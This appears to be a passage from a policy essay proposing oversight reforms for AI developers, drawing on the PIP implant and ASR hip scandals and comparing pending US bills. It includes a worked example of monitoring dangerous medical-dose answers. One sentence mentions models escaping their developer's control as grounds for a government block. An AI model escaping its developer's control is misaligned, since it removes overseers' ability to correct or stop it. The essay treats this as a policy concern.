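Users can sometimes supply data without the company's help. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla ran a study in which volunteers installed a browser extension and flagged YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Dai and colleagues, the study found that YouTube's recommendations led to a disproportionate share of these videos and that the problem was worse for people who didn't speak English. YouTube never disclosed whether it changed its algorithm in response. A similar study of AI could collect chats that volunteers donate, though volunteers are rarely typical users.

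### Change who chooses the auditor

PIP chose and paid its auditor, TÜV, but the French regulator also missed the fraud, so the case is only moderate evidence for changing who pays auditors. It is much stronger evidence for requiring auditors to compare a company's records with records kept by someone else.

Under a neutral system, developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would assign the auditor and set the scope of its work. The developer couldn't dismiss the auditor or put topics off limits, as OpenAI did when it kept METR and Redwood from investigating its security failures. Auditors would rotate every few years so that none depended on one company's goodwill.

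Two proposals in Washington would let AI developers pay their own auditors, under different conditions. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). TÜV's fee for auditing PIP didn't depend on the results either, but PIP could still have taken its business elsewhere.

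For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act adds a stronger check by licensed "independent verification organisations". An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the required standard, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives the organisation a good reason to record its doubts. However, the standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so it could be difficult to prove that a model fell short.

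Losing a licence also doesn't compensate anyone. Making auditors liable for negligence would both deter carelessness and compensate victims, but only if courts moved faster than they did over PIP. Suppose a missed fault would cost an auditor $100 million in damages, and careful work would reduce the chance of missing it from 3% to 1%. That care is worth $2 million to the auditor if damages are due immediately, but only about $830,000 if they are due 13 years later, at an interest rate of 7%. A compulsory insurance fund would shorten victims' wait by paying them first and seeking to recover the money from the auditor later.

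Unlimited liability could drive small nonprofit evaluators out of the work, so the law would probably need to cap it. Auditors might also demand excessive testing to protect themselves. Negligence would be hard to show where no audit method exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for federal rules because its most important requirements, including outside audits, rely on methods that nobody has developed yet.

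Auditors can start with simpler work, such as checking whether a company logged its complaints and reported the right ones. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of a decision and truly independent verification. Without them, a company could reconstruct its reasoning after an accident and make a careless decision look considered.

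### Protect people who speak up

In one very clear case, inspectors might never have found PIP's fraud without the evidence that a former employee took out of the company.

California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. A broader law would cover contractors and former staff, and let them give confidential documents to the regulator despite any secrecy agreement. It should also cover ordinary harms, because an engineer who knows that a company is closing complaints about medical advice may have no catastrophic danger to report.

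Legal protection for employees who disclose problems is one of the cheapest reforms, but it carries some risk. An employee could misunderstand a problem, or could use the law as cover for taking trade secrets. Sending disclosures to the regulator first would limit the damage from both. A company could evade the law by restricting information to a few loyal staff or by punishing whistleblowers in ways that are hard to prove, such as giving them poor performance reviews.

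Campaigners don't always treat whistleblower protection as a priority. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that "multiple whistleblower accounts" were among the reasons to act. But their letter left whistleblower protection out of its minimum requirements and listed it with other measures that deserve attention. The PIP case suggests that it should be a minimum requirement, because an auditor without help from inside the company may never find out what to ask for.

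### Agree in advance when to act

Australia's regulator knew for two years that the ASR resurfacing hip was failing too often, but it had no rule for when to withdraw a product. The case is strong evidence that open-ended discussion tends to delay action. It doesn't show that an automatic pause would work well, because nobody tried one.

For AI, the regulator could choose about 200 risky uses and agree with the developer before release on the expected rate of dangerous answers, the number of dangerous answers that triggers a review, the time allowed for an explanation, and what happens if the explanation fails. One use might be questions about how much liquid painkiller to give a child. Suppose 1 in 1,000 answers normally gives a dangerous dose. Each month, an independent group would draw 2,000 of these answers at random from the logs and have pharmacists grade them. The pharmacists should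 find about two dangerous answers, and seven or more would trigger a review.

If nothing has changed, seven or more will appear by chance in about 0.45% of months. If the true rate has risen sixfold, the count will reach seven about 95% of the time. Monitoring 200 uses would produce roughly one false alarm a month. That is tolerable if an alarm only starts a review, but not if it shuts down a service that millions of people rely on. A pause should therefore follow only if the developer can't explain the result within two weeks.

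Checking 400,000 answers a month at two minutes each would take about 90 full-time graders. Software could screen the answers first, though someone would have to check that the software wasn't missing the same errors as the model. The regulator could also sample lower-risk uses less often.

Developers already set some thresholds for themselves, as Anthropic did for AI-accelerated research, but they also decide when they have crossed them. A developer facing outside thresholds might argue for a generous expected rate or train its model especially carefully on the topics it knew the regulator was watching. That training could improve answers on watched topics, such as children's medicines, while other topics were neglected. The regulator could keep part of its list secret to encourage developers to work on other topics too.

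### Give a regulator the staff and power to act

The FDA left its recall power unused for a long time, and the French device regulator had five inspectors. These facts are strong evidence that legal authority does little without staff. The ASR hip's withdrawal in Australia suggests that a credible demand can be enough to get a product withdrawn, even without a formal order.

An AI regulator should be able to order a developer to take steps short of full withdrawal, such as adding a warning, switching off one feature or restoring the previous version. Restoring an older model for two weeks would disrupt users much less than losing the service, so the regulator would need less evidence to justify it. The developer could appeal, but the order would apply in the meantime.

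A regulator with 300 employees at $300,000 each would cost $90 million a year. A 0.1% levy on developers' combined revenue of $90 billion would pay for it. Industry funding could make the regulator too sympathetic to the companies, so lawmakers should fix the levy in law and give developers no say over the budget.

Anthropic's draft bill would give the government a much narrower power to stop a model. Bot Mutiny reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so bad medical advice wouldn't qualify, no matter how many people it hurt.

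Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. A high bar for issuing orders does protect a company from officials who act on a rumour or for political reasons. But a better safeguard would be to make the strongest orders harder to issue and keep the mild ones easy.

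Companies could still avoid the regulator's orders by moving abroad or by releasing open weights, which no one can recall. The regulator would have to act before an open-weight release, when it would have much weaker evidence about how people would use the model.

### What the bills in Congress would do

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The newest is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026.

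| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Introduced in July, revised in November | Introduced in December | Discussion draft, published in December |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Standard for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
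| Power to stop a model | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency halts |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to these changes. It would use government evaluators, which avoids the problem of auditors looking for their next contract. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which might have helped Hugging Face. Its sponsors say it includes incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, by which time developers might have replaced their current models several times.

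The MONITOR Act's approval system could keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, but the problems with hip and breast implants appeared after those devices were approved. The FRONTIER Act's July text is useful on auditors and loss of control, but its definition of harm leaves out injuries that happen to one person at a time.

All three bills seem much stronger on testing models than on finding out what happens to users. Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the SAFE AI Act sponsors' statement mentions a reporting channel for users, usage counts filed outside the company, or a public incident database. Both are summaries, so the bills may include some of these measures. Any that are missing would be relatively cheap to add.

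Narrower bills would fill some of the gaps. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would also decide which models the law covered (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to preserve records for investigators and be able to shut their systems down (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). In November, lawmakers proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). If it were independent, such a board could examine AI incidents as crash investigators examine aviation accidents.

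### One fault, followed for seven months

Suppose parents ask a popular assistant 400,000 times a month how much liquid painkiller to give a child. Normally 0.1% of the answers, or 400, recommend a dangerous dose. An update makes the assistant confuse two strengths of the medicine, and the rate rises to 0.6%, or 2,400. A quarter of parents follow the bad advice, and 2% of the children who get the wrong dose need hospital treatment. The update therefore puts ten extra children in hospital each month.

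| Month | Today's arrangements | With the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten extra children go to ten different hospitals, which record accidental overdoses | Pharmacists find 12 dangerous answers in the monthly sample, which triggers a review |
| 2 | Staff at the developer read 24 complaints separately and blame parents for misreading labels | Version codes connect the errors to the update, and the developer restores the old version mid-month |
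| 3 | A doctor sees the advice on a parent's phone and writes to the developer | The developer warns the 3,600 users who got a dangerous answer, and an auditor checks that the faulty version is no longer running |
| 4 | Staff ask the assistant the same question 20 times, get 20 safe answers and close the case | The regulator publishes the incident with the usage figures |
| 5 | The developer releases a new model built from the faulty one, with the same error | The developer tests its next model for the same error before release |
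| 6 | A newspaper finds three affected families, and more come forward | Researchers link the conversations to hospital records to count the injuries |
| 7 | The developer finds the fault and corrects it at the end of the month | Monthly sampling continues |
| Extra children in hospital | 70 | 15 |

Everyone in the middle column could be acting honestly. The staff who tested the assistant in month four made a reasonable attempt, but a model that is wrong 0.6% of the time has about an 89% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. California's law wouldn't require a report of any of these injuries. European rules might, but probably only after the developer had connected an injury with its model.

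In the right-hand column, users' complaints are a second way to reach the same answer. If 1% of people who get a dangerous dose complain, complaints rise from four a month to 24. Anyone who grouped them by subject and version would notice the increase, even if children's medicines weren't among the 200 uses the regulator was watching.

These numbers are invented and favor the reforms. A careful developer might find the fault in its own logs on the first day without any new law. The changes would also be slow to reveal a smaller fault. If the rate of dangerous answers rose only from 0.1% to 0.15%, one extra child a month would need hospital treatment. Complaints would rise from four to six, which would look like chance, and the monthly sample would take about two and a half years on average to trigger a review. Grading 20,000 answers a month instead of 2,000 would cut that to about three months,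 at ten times the cost.
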